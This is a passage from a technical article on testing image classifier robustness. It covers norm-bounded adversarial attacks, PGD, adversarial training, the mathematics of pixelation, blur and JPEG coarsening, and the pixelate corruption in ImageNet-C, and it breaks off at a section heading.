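# Pixelation and Other Image Transformations as Tests of Classifier Robustness

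## Image classifiers, attacks and what counts as a fair transformation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list. To test its robustness, researchers alter pictures in ways that leave the right answer unchanged and count how often the classifier still gives it. Most of these tests add faint noise, designed to mislead the classifier but barely noticeable to people. Other tests make the picture coarser, for example by replacing small squares of it with flat patches of colour, as television editors do to hide a face. Others rotate, warp or recolour it. These changes are easy to see and, measured pixel by pixel, very large. If they are not too strong, people can still name the object, but classifiers often fail to.

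### Images as numbers, and the usual test

The classifier receives a colour image as an array of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that 0 means no light and 1 means full brightness. A 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size, is a list *x* of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function *f* that assigns one of *k* labels to every possible *x*.

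Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of numbers called parameters. For each image, the network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the parameters, over many labelled images, to lower the loss *L*, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. Attacks keep the parameters fixed and change the image to raise the same loss.

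The usual test set comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check them. The classification task has 1,000 categories, and each photograph has one correct label. Researchers train on about 1.28 million images and normally report accuracy on a separate set of 50,000.

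ResNet-50 is still the usual baseline. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced its design, of which ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version. Each block of layers computes a correction, which the network adds to the block's input, and this made very deep networks much easier to train. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1 percent of unaltered ("clean") ImageNet images, according to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). Newer networks exceed 87 percent.

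### Adversarial examples and the norm bound

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make neural networks misclassify almost any picture by changing it very slightly. For an image *x*, they searched for the smallest change *r* that made the classifier return a chosen wrong label, keeping every value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1. They succeeded on every sample they tried. In one demonstration, a well-known network labelled a whole set of photographs "ostrich" after alterations that were hard to see. Random noise does far less damage. On pictures of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51 percent, while much fainter calculated changes reduced it to zero.

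Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images adversarial examples. The term has no single agreed definition, but Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give a common one: the classifier labels the new image differently from the original, and the two images look alike. No one knows how to write "look alike" as a formula, so researchers have mostly replaced it with a distance between the two images.

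A norm measures the size of a change δ, the list of differences between the new image and the old one. Two norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, so limiting it allows small changes to every pixel but no large ones. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so limiting it allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

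The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. A norm-bounded attack searches for a misclassified image among those within ε of the original. A typical L-infinity budget is 8/255, which means no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps, about 3 percent of the range. On ImageNet the usual budget is now 4/255, as in the evaluations from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which draw on the public RobustBench ranking of robust classifiers.

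The standard measure of robustness is accuracy in the worst case. Let S(*x*) be the set of images that the attacker may substitute for *x*, and let *y* be the correct label. Then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]\Big]$$

The bracket 𝟏[…] equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is taken over S(*x*), so a test image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every image in S(*x*) right. 𝔼 averages over the test images. In a norm-bounded test, S(*x*) contains all images within ε of *x*, but the formula works for any set. It assumes that *y* is the right answer for every image in the set, and a test is fair only if that holds.

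### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

No one can check every image within a budget, so researchers search for one that the classifier gets wrong. They use the gradient of the loss, which shows for each of the 150,528 values whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to change the image in a single step, moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

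They also explained why such small steps can change a classifier's output so much. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight of average size *m* and adds up the results. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one:

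1. Start from a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, and if time allows start again from another random image.

In symbols, with θ for the network's parameters and Π for the return to within the budget in step 4:

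$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. They ran it on a handful of images, from 100,000 random starting points for each, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences.

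An attack can fail even when a misclassified image exists, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy. The gap can be large. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) says that by mid-2018, stronger attacks had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported. Many evaluations now also use AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks.

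Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training data. At each step the trainer attacks the current network, then trains it on the attacked images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it produces. This makes a classifier more robust to the attack but less accurate on clean images. Kaufmann and colleagues found that PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 percent to 0. A ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks of size 8/255 kept 38.9 percent accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean images was only 54.5 percent.

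### Why researchers chose norms

Researchers limited attacks to small changes mainly because these should not alter an image's correct label. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to withstand small changes because a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another. If that is right, every image close to a labelled photograph has the same label, and nobody needs to check it by eye.

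In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gave a practical reason for limiting the size of the change. Ideally researchers would test a classifier on every possible input, but paying people to label attacked images is slow and expensive, while copying labels from nearby photographs is cheap and automatic. On this view, the limit ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, and it isn't meant to hide the attack. Mądry and colleagues gave a somewhat different reason. They wanted the allowed set to capture images that look alike to people, took the L-infinity limit as a natural choice, and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

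The choice of norm matters when an altered image is given the original's label. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits and found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 and a noisy copy of it were 4.8 apart, although no pixel in the copy had changed by more than 0.3. A different digit can therefore be closer in L2 than the same digit with noise. In L-infinity, the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, much farther than the noisy copy was from its original. This is one argument for using L-infinity in image recognition. Goodfellow and colleagues had given another in 2014. An image stored with 8 bits per value loses any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore differences smaller than that.

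Convenience was another reason to use L-infinity budgets. An attacker can bring an image back within the budget just by clipping each pixel value to its allowed range, and in the PGD experiments, gradient steps searched the set of allowed images well.

### Large changes that leave the label alone

A small difference in pixel values may ensure that two images show the same thing, but images with large differences can show the same thing too. Pixelation, or block averaging, replaces every pixel in a square block with the block's average colour. In a photograph of a black cat against a white wall, a block that is half cat and half wall turns mid-grey, and every value in it changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about sixteen times a perturbation budget of 8/255. With small blocks, the cat's outline becomes a fine staircase, but the picture still plainly shows a cat.

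Rotating the original photograph by one degree, in a picture 224 pixels wide, moves the middle of each side by about two pixels. Where the cat's outline crosses those areas, some pixels switch from black to white, a change of 1, which is the largest possible L-infinity distance. Most people would not notice the rotation. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point with a one-pixel shift, which for most images is a large change in any of these norms.

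Noise within the budget can also be obvious to people when it falls on a smooth, evenly coloured surface, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's judgements with the whole family of pixel norms and several other measures of similarity, and none of them fitted human perception. The paper also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks.

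### Coarsening, label-preserving changes and two kinds of robustness

A non-norm transformation changes an image within limits on the type and strength of the change, such as a rotation of at most 30 degrees, but with no limit on distance in pixel values. Attacks that use these transformations are also called "semantic", as in *TaFD* (2026), or "unrestricted", as in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), though the second name is loose because the image must keep its meaning. Such an attack can still have a budget. Kaufmann and colleagues define each of their attacks by a function with adjustable settings and limit the size of those settings. One of their attacks sets how strongly to pixelate each block.

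Coarsening is any operation that removes fine spatial detail from an image. Besides pixelation, the main forms are these:

- Downsampling shrinks an image to fewer pixels, and a tester usually enlarges it again to the size that the classifier expects.
- Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of the pixels around it.
- JPEG compression describes each small patch of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds off their strengths, which at strong settings erases the finest patterns.

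A change is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same afterwards. Researchers can assume this only for changes within a small norm budget, so for larger changes they ask people or look at the images themselves. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) tuned each alteration until at most 2 of 50 sample images were unrecognisable. Whether a change preserves the label also depends on the list of labels. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, and a change that leaves a dog recognisable as a dog may hide its breed. Stimberg and colleagues therefore scored their test on 16 broad classes. Averaging the whole photograph into a single block would hide the correct label under any list, so a coarsening test always needs a limit on its strength.

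Average-case robustness is accuracy under a fixed or random version of a transformation. Worst-case robustness is accuracy under the version that is most harmful for the particular image and classifier. The two can differ widely. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees together with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76 percent on clean ImageNet images, 63 percent when they chose the rotation and shift at random, and 31 percent when they tried a grid of combinations on each image and counted it as wrong if any combination caused an error. The random test approximates accidental variation, such as that from a photographer's unsteady hand, while the grid approximates an opponent who can try repeatedly.

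### The early case for tests beyond norms

Objections to relying on norms are nearly as old as norm-bounded attacks. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first showing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks. In 2017, Engstrom's group argued that these failures matter even when nobody is attacking, because off-centre and tilted objects are common in photographs, whereas calculated noise is unlikely to arise by accident.

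In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether norm-bounded attacks represent real security threats. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only within a norm budget. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the stream and will put up with the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues proposed several other rules, including a content-preserving one that lets the attacker change the image in any way that leaves its content clear. Coarsening tests fit that rule. Their criticism was aimed at papers that claimed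 to improve security, and they accepted that there could be other scientific reasons to study norm-bounded noise.

The same year, Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper and an inventor of the one-step attack, called the norm-bounded test a "toy game." He still defended its use in basic research because its rules are clear and defenders had found it extremely hard to win. But he thought a practical way to measure performance in more realistic settings would be one of the most useful things anyone could build.

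Kaufmann and colleagues added that defenders rarely know in advance which attacks they will face. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. Stimberg and colleagues, most of them at Google, later reported the same problem in content moderation, where people who post prohibited images openly alter them every day and need only keep them readable to other people.

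## What pixelation does to an image, mathematically

Pixelation by block averaging is exactly linear, which is unusual for such a large change to an image. It averages the red, green and blue values separately.

### Block averaging is a projection

Let each block contain *n* pixels, so *n* = 4 for 2×2 blocks, and let *B*(*i*) be the block that contains pixel *i*. Block averaging is the map *P* with

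$$P(x)_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in B(i)} x_j$$

Each output value is a sum of input values with fixed weights, so *P* is linear: *P*(*x* + *z*) = *P*(*x*) + *P*(*z*) for any images or noise patterns *x* and *z*.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, a paper on repairing degraded images, split the operation into two steps. A matrix *A* shrinks the image by replacing each block with one number, its average. A matrix *A*† enlarges the result by copying that number back into all *n* pixels. Pixelation is the two in sequence, *P* = *A*†*A*. Enlarging a small image and then shrinking it returns the same small image, because the average of *n* equal numbers is that number. So *AA*† changes nothing, and

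$$P^2 = A^\dagger (A A^\dagger) A = A^\dagger A = P$$

Pixelating an image a second time therefore has no further effect. Mathematicians call a linear map with this property a projection.

Pixelating an image a second time on the same grid changes nothing, but using a different grid can change it. Averaging a row of pixels in twos and then in threes gives the first three pixels the value (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3 + (*x*₃ + *x*₄)/6, which no single block average would produce. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, call a transformation non-resolvable if applying it twice is not always equivalent to applying it once at some other strength, and they give pixelation as an example.

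### The nearest blocky image

*P*(*x*) is also the closest block-constant image to *x* in L2, meaning the closest among all images whose blocks are each a single flat colour. To see why, take one block with average *m* and suppose someone paints it a flat colour *c* instead. The squared distance is

$$\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-c)^2=\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-m)^2+n(m-c)^2$$

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average add up to zero. Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is smallest, at zero, when *c* = *m*. Adding up the blocks gives the distance that pixelation moves the whole image:

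$$\|x-P(x)\|_2^2=\sum_{B}\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-m_B)^2$$

The distance between the original image and its pixelated version comes only from variation within the blocks. Fur, foliage and outlines therefore account for nearly all of it, and a clear sky adds almost nothing.

In L-infinity distance, the flat colour closest to a block is halfway between its darkest and lightest values, which is not always the block's average. Three black pixels and one white one average 0.25, which changes the white pixel by 0.75, while a mid-grey of 0.5 changes every pixel by 0.5. If a block's darkest and lightest values differ by more than 2ε, no flat version of it lies within an L-infinity budget of ε. For a budget of 8/255, the largest allowed difference is 16/255, about 6 percent of the brightness range.

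### Two worked blocks

| Values in a 2×2 block | Average | Changes | Largest change (L-infinity) | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3, −0.1, +0.1, −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.447 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.01, −0.01, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

The budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. Pixelating the high-contrast block changes two of its values by nearly ten times that much, while the changes to the nearly flat block are well within the budget.

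The gap is large in L2 as well. An attacker who moves all four values by the full 8/255 changes the block by 0.063 in L2, a seventh of what pixelation does to the high-contrast block. If every block of a 224 × 224 colour image had that much contrast, pixelation would move the image by about 87 in L2, while an attacker within the L-infinity budget could move it by at most about 12.

Partial coarsening blends the original with its pixelated version:

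$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,P(x), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The change is *x*ₜ − *x* = *t*(*P*(*x*) − *x*), so every pixel's change grows in proportion to *t*. The blended image leaves the budget when the pixel that moves furthest does, at

$$t^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{\max_i |x_i - P(x)_i|}$$

For the high-contrast block this is 0.0314/0.3, or about 0.105. Its values are then 0.23, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.77, so it has lost only a tenth of its contrast when it reaches the limit. With the smaller budget of 4/255, it reaches the limit at about 0.052. The nearly flat block stays within the limit even at *t* = 1. In a whole photograph, one pixel on a sharp edge is enough to determine *t*\*, even if the rest is smooth.

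### What a norm-bounded guarantee covers

Some researchers go beyond attacking a classifier and prove that it is robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) sets out the usual form of proof, which shows that the network gives the right label to every image within an L-infinity distance ε of one image *x*. In the worst case, the computation that exact methods need for such a proof grows exponentially with the size of the network.

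If every pixel of *x* lies within ε of its block's average, the proof covers *P*(*x*), and the classifier is certain to label it correctly. Otherwise, the proof covers only the blends up to *t*\*, and the classifier may be right or wrong about those past that point, including the pixelated image itself. For ordinary photographs and ε = 8/255, the proof almost never covers the pixelated image, because a single high-contrast block among the 12,544 in a 224 × 224 image is enough to exceed ε.

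Centring the proof on the pixelated image doesn't solve this. Such a proof would show that the classifier gives images close to *P*(*x*) the same label as *P*(*x*), but if it mislabels *P*(*x*), it would mislabel them all.

A useful guarantee for pixelation has to limit the strength of the transformation instead. Hao and colleagues built one on randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many randomly transformed copies of the image. If the leading label is far enough ahead of the runner-up, a theorem gives a range of strengths within which the answer cannot change. The simplest version of the theorem works for transformations such as Gaussian blur, where two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. Pixelation lacks that property, so Hao and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate it, added noise inside that network so that they could prove a guarantee,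 and bounded the error that the imitation introduces. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier and depends on the imitation being close.

### Averaging, sampling and false patterns

Another way to describe pixelation is by spatial frequency. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast ones for fine detail. Averaging *b* neighbouring pixels multiplies the height of a wave that has *f* cycles per pixel by

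$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi b f)}{b\,\sin(\pi f)}\right|$$

With blocks four pixels wide, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 91 percent of its height, and one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 65 percent. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels disappears, because each block contains one full cycle. Some shorter waves partly survive, such as one that repeats every 2⅔ pixels, which keeps 27 percent.

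Pixelation then keeps one number per block. With blocks four pixels wide, these numbers cannot represent any wave that repeats more often than every eight pixels, so what is left of the faster waves appears as slower waves that were not in the original image. This effect is called aliasing. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates it with a photograph of a brick wall. Keeping only every *k*-th pixel turns the regular rows of bricks into speckle, but blurring the photograph first keeps the wall recognisable.

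Pixelating thin stripes can produce a false pattern, an effect called aliasing. For example, the row of pixels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 repeats every three pixels. Pixelating it in blocks of two gives block averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the row becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and repeats every six pixels instead. Keeping every second pixel without averaging would give 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which has the same false spacing but twice the contrast, so averaging weakens aliasing but does not remove it.

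Enlarging the blocks back to full size adds sharp edges that the original lacked. For example, a row of eight pixels that rises from 0 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 becomes four pixels of 0.15 followed by four of 0.55, so the largest difference between neighbours grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Sharp jumps contain high frequencies, so pixelation adds new high-frequency content along the edges of its blocks while removing the original high-frequency content inside them.

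That may be why pixelation looks unusual in measurements. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) reports how much each image corruption in a standard set changes each frequency, averaged over 10,000 small photographs. Noise changed all frequencies about equally, and the effect of blur fell off exponentially across them. The other digital corruptions resembled noise or blur, but pixelation was an outlier.

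Most of a photograph's variation is at low spatial frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by averaging the frequency content of a set of small natural images. Moderate pixelation can therefore change many pixels by far more than a norm budget allows while preserving most of the image's broad structure.

### Blur, bicubic shrinking and JPEG

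Blur weakens fast waves but keeps every pixel, so it causes no aliasing and adds no block edges. Repeated blurring changes the image further each time, unlike repeated pixelation. Gaussian blur weights nearby pixels by a bell curve. In exact arithmetic, it reduces every wave without removing any completely, so someone who knew the blur could reverse it. In practice, rounding the result to 256 brightness levels prevents this.

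Shrinking an image means filtering it and then sampling it. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) compare the common filters in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. The box filter is plain block averaging. Bilinear filters use triangular weights, bicubic filters use a smooth cubic curve, and Lanczos filters come closest to the ideal filter, which would keep all slow waves and remove all fast ones. Bicubic and Lanczos filters have some negative weights, so they can overshoot next to a sharp edge and produce values darker or lighter than anything nearby. The effect is strong with ideal filters, for which *New Filters for Image Interpolation and Resizing* (2023) describes highly visible ripples, known as ringing, around printed text.

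The width of the filter matters more than its shape. To prevent aliasing, the filter has to widen as the image shrinks. Parmar and colleagues found that the PIL library did this, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. They shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with different software and compared the results using FID, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a neural network. Compared with PIL's bicubic filter, PIL's bilinear filter gave a distance of 0.64, PyTorch's bilinear filter gave 4.36, and keeping the nearest pixel gave 7.43. Artificial faces from a leading image generator of the time were only 2.98 away from real ones. Two laboratories that both report a test on "downsampled" images may therefore have tested quite different images.

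JPEG compression removes detail by rounding. It converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, stores the colour channels at lower resolution, and cuts each channel into 8×8 patches. The discrete cosine transform then rewrites each patch as 64 wave patterns, each with a strength *c*. JPEG rounds every strength to a multiple of a step size *q*:

$$c \;\rightarrow\; q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

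With a rounding step of 20, a strength of 7 becomes 0 and a strength of 33 becomes 40. The steps are larger for high-frequency waves, which people see less well, so most fine patterns round to zero. Because rounding is not linear, whether a detail survives depends on its strength as well as its frequency, and a bold texture can remain where a faint one at the same frequency disappears. Rounding changes each strength by at most half its step. Apart from the final rounding of pixel values, the L2 change to an 8×8 patch is therefore at most half the square root of the sum of the squared steps. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this, with a budget that limits the step sizes instead of the pixel values.

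JPEG compression can affect a network a lot even when people notice no change. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel photographs of faces at PIL's default JPEG quality of 75, the images looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was about 21.

### Which noise survives pixelation

Because *P* is linear, pixelating an attacked image *x* + δ gives *P*(*x*) + *P*(δ). The noise δ always splits into two parts:

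$$\delta = P(\delta) + \big(\delta - P(\delta)\big)$$

Pixelation *P* replaces each pixel with the average of its block, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (*P*² = *P*). It therefore preserves the block averages *P*(δ) of a perturbation δ and removes the remainder δ − *P*(δ), which averages to zero in every block. With 2×2 blocks, a checkerboard of +8/255 and −8/255 vanishes completely, while 8/255 added to all four pixels of a block remains at full strength.

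Random noise falls in between. If the values in a block of *n* pixels vary independently, averaging divides their variance by *n*. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for shrinking in general, that noise spread evenly over all frequencies keeps 1/*s*² of its energy when the image shrinks by a factor *s*. They study noise that people add to their own photographs to stop AI editing tools from altering them. They made this noise for 2-megapixel photographs at full size and measured how much it changed the edited result using LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look. The change was 0.157 with no shrinking, 0.077 after shrinking by a factor of two and 0.044 after a factor of three. Amplitude scales with the square root of energy, so the noise's amplitude should fall to a half and a third, and the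 measured effects are close to that.

Attack noise computed without taking averaging into account behaves much like this. Yin and colleagues found that PGD noise against an ordinarily trained network was spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, but against an adversarially trained network it was concentrated in low frequencies, which averaging mostly preserves.

An attacker who knows the grid can avoid the loss entirely. Guo and colleagues show that averaging never increases the L-infinity size of noise, so the noise that reaches the small image always stays within the original budget. They also show that the attacker can produce any noise within that budget in the small image, including the most damaging, by copying each value across its whole block. However, the attacker can choose fewer values independently, 9,408 instead of 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image with 4×4 blocks.

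The cost of that restriction is easy to calculate for the classifier in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, which adds up its inputs with weights *w*. Without pixelation, the shift they described is ε times the sum of all |*w*ᵢ|. With pixelation the shift is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{B}\Big|\sum_{i \in B} w_i\Big|$$

Pixelation averages the pixels in each block, so weights that alternate in sign within a block cancel. This makes a classifier that relies on fine texture much harder to attack. If the weights within each block share a sign, pixelation gives no protection. How well coarsening protects a classifier therefore depends on which features the classifier uses.

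### Lost information and unused information

Pixelation can also remove differences that matter for the correct label. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with pairs of images. Most image software resizes in whole-number arithmetic, so a pattern can cancel exactly. The pattern +1, −1 across neighbouring columns cancels under box averaging by two, and +1, −3, +3, −1, or any multiple of it, cancels under bicubic shrinking by two. The paper uses such patterns to draw a mark that people can see at full size, so that one image of a pair has three marks and the other has two. After resizing, the two files were identical bit for bit. No model that receives only the resized image can do better than chance at telling which original it came from.

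They made 45 such pairs for three models that answer questions about images, and all 45 matched exactly. But the construction needs particular resizing ratios. It worked for 17 of the 20 setups they examined, all with whole-number ratios, and they note that natural images rarely have a suitable size. The pairs show that resizing can erase the answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

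Coarsening an image cannot add information about its label. If *g* is the best possible classifier of pixelated images, then pixelating an image and applying *g* is itself a way to classify original images, so the best classifier of original images is at least as accurate. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states the result for any feature that a program computes from an image. Information theorists call the general principle the data processing inequality.

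The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach is the Bayes error. In the notation of *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020), it is

$$R^*_X = \mathbb{E}_X\big[1 - \max_y\, p(y \mid X)\big]$$

The best classifier picks the most probable label for each image and is wrong whenever the true label is a different one. Let Δ\* be the amount by which a transformation raises this classifier's error rate. By the argument above, Δ\* is never negative. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that Δ\* is zero for any reversible transformation. Gaussian blur is reversible in exact arithmetic, so it does not raise the error rate of an ideal classifier.

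Pixelation is not reversible, but Δ\* can still be zero. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) show in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that, for two classes, the error stays the same exactly when no coarse image could have come both from an original that favours one class and from an original that favours the other. If every photograph that pixelates to a given blocky picture shows a cat, the missing detail doesn't matter. But suppose ten equally likely photographs of terriers all pixelate to the same picture, eight of one breed and two of another. The best answer is the more common breed, which is wrong two times in ten even if the breed was clear in every original photograph.

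Real classifiers are not ideal, so their accuracy can rise after an image loses information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse a classifier that learns the average of each of two classes from *N* examples and assigns a new item to the nearer one. They prove that for any finite *N*, suitably reducing the number of dimensions lowers its error. With *N* = 10, 1,000 dimensions and moderately separated classes (a squared separation of 4 in their formula), the error is about 30 percent. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions lowers it to about 10 percent, and with unlimited examples it would be 2.3 percent either way. The reduction must keep the direction in which the classes differ, and block averaging does that only if they differ in coarse features. Turgeman and Tirer add that processing also helps a trained classifier when it makes test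 images more like the training images, for example by removing attack noise.

Any fall in a classifier's accuracy on coarse images therefore has two parts. Write *a* for the classifier's accuracy on original images and *a*ₚ for its accuracy on pixelated ones, and write *a*\* and *a*\*ₚ for the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on each. Then

$$a - a_P = \underbrace{(a^* - a^*_P)}_{\text{detail lost for every classifier}} + \underbrace{\big[(a^*_P - a_P) - (a^* - a)\big]}_{\text{failure to use what remains}}$$

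Δ\* is the drop in accuracy due to lost detail, and it is the same for every classifier. The bracketed part is how much pixelation widens the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the best possible accuracy. For example, suppose pixelation lowers the best possible accuracy from 95 to 90 percent and a particular classifier's accuracy from 76 to 40. Of the 36 points the classifier loses, 5 are due to lost detail. The other 31 are due to the classifier, whose gap grew from 19 points to 50. The bracketed part can also be negative, as when a classifier never used fine detail and so loses less accuracy than an ideal one would.

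Nobody can calculate the best possible accuracies for real photographs, but they can be bounded. A person who sees only the pixelated images is also a classifier, so *a*\*ₚ is at least as high as human accuracy. If people correctly name 90 percent of the pixelated images, lost detail can account for at most 10 points of any classifier's fall. The accuracy of a network trained on pixelated images is also a lower bound on *a*\*ₚ, and some experiments use such a network to separate the effect of lost detail from the rest of the fall.

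## Benchmarks that coarsen every image by a fixed amount

The simplest way to test classifiers on coarsened images is to alter a set of labelled photographs once, with fixed settings, and run every classifier on the results. In the formula for accuracy under attack, S(*x*) then contains a single image, so the test measures average-case robustness. It needs little computation, and laboratories that use the same stored images can compare their scores directly.

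### The pixelate corruption in ImageNet-C

The best-known fixed test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They altered ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways, which they call corruptions, at five levels of severity each, producing 3.75 million images. Four kinds of blur, JPEG compression and pixelation (listed as "pixelate") remove fine detail. The other nine corruptions add noise or weather, change brightness or contrast, or stretch parts of the image. Researchers may train their classifiers on other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 because the scores would then overstate the classifier's robustness.

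The pixelate program shrinks each photograph to a fraction of its width and height and then enlarges it again, with a box filter both ways. The Python library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the published code. For a 224 × 224 image, its settings work out as follows:

| Severity | Fraction of width and height | Pixels per side after shrinking | Width of each block in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
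| 1 | 0.6 | 134 | 1 or 2 pixels |
| 2 | 0.5 | 112 | 2 pixels |
| 3 | 0.4 | 89 | 2 or 3 pixels |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67 | 3 or 4 pixels |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56 | 4 pixels |

Severities 2 and 5 are exactly the block averaging *P*, with 2×2 and 4×4 blocks. At the other severities, the 224-pixel side does not divide evenly, so the blocks have mixed sizes. Severity 5 reduces the original 50,176 pixels to 3,136 single-colour blocks. The JPEG corruption is harsh by everyday standards, with quality settings from 25 down to 7, compared with a default of 75 in the PIL library.

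The code uses much milder settings for small images. At severity 1, it shrinks a 32-pixel image only to 30 pixels, which merges two pairs of rows and two pairs of columns and leaves the rest unchanged. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. A pixelate score from the small-image edition of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles pixelated photographs of normal size.

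Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the altered photographs as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every pixelated image in the benchmark also has slight JPEG damage. In their instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they strongly prefer that researchers use these files instead of recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on the same images.

### Mean corruption error

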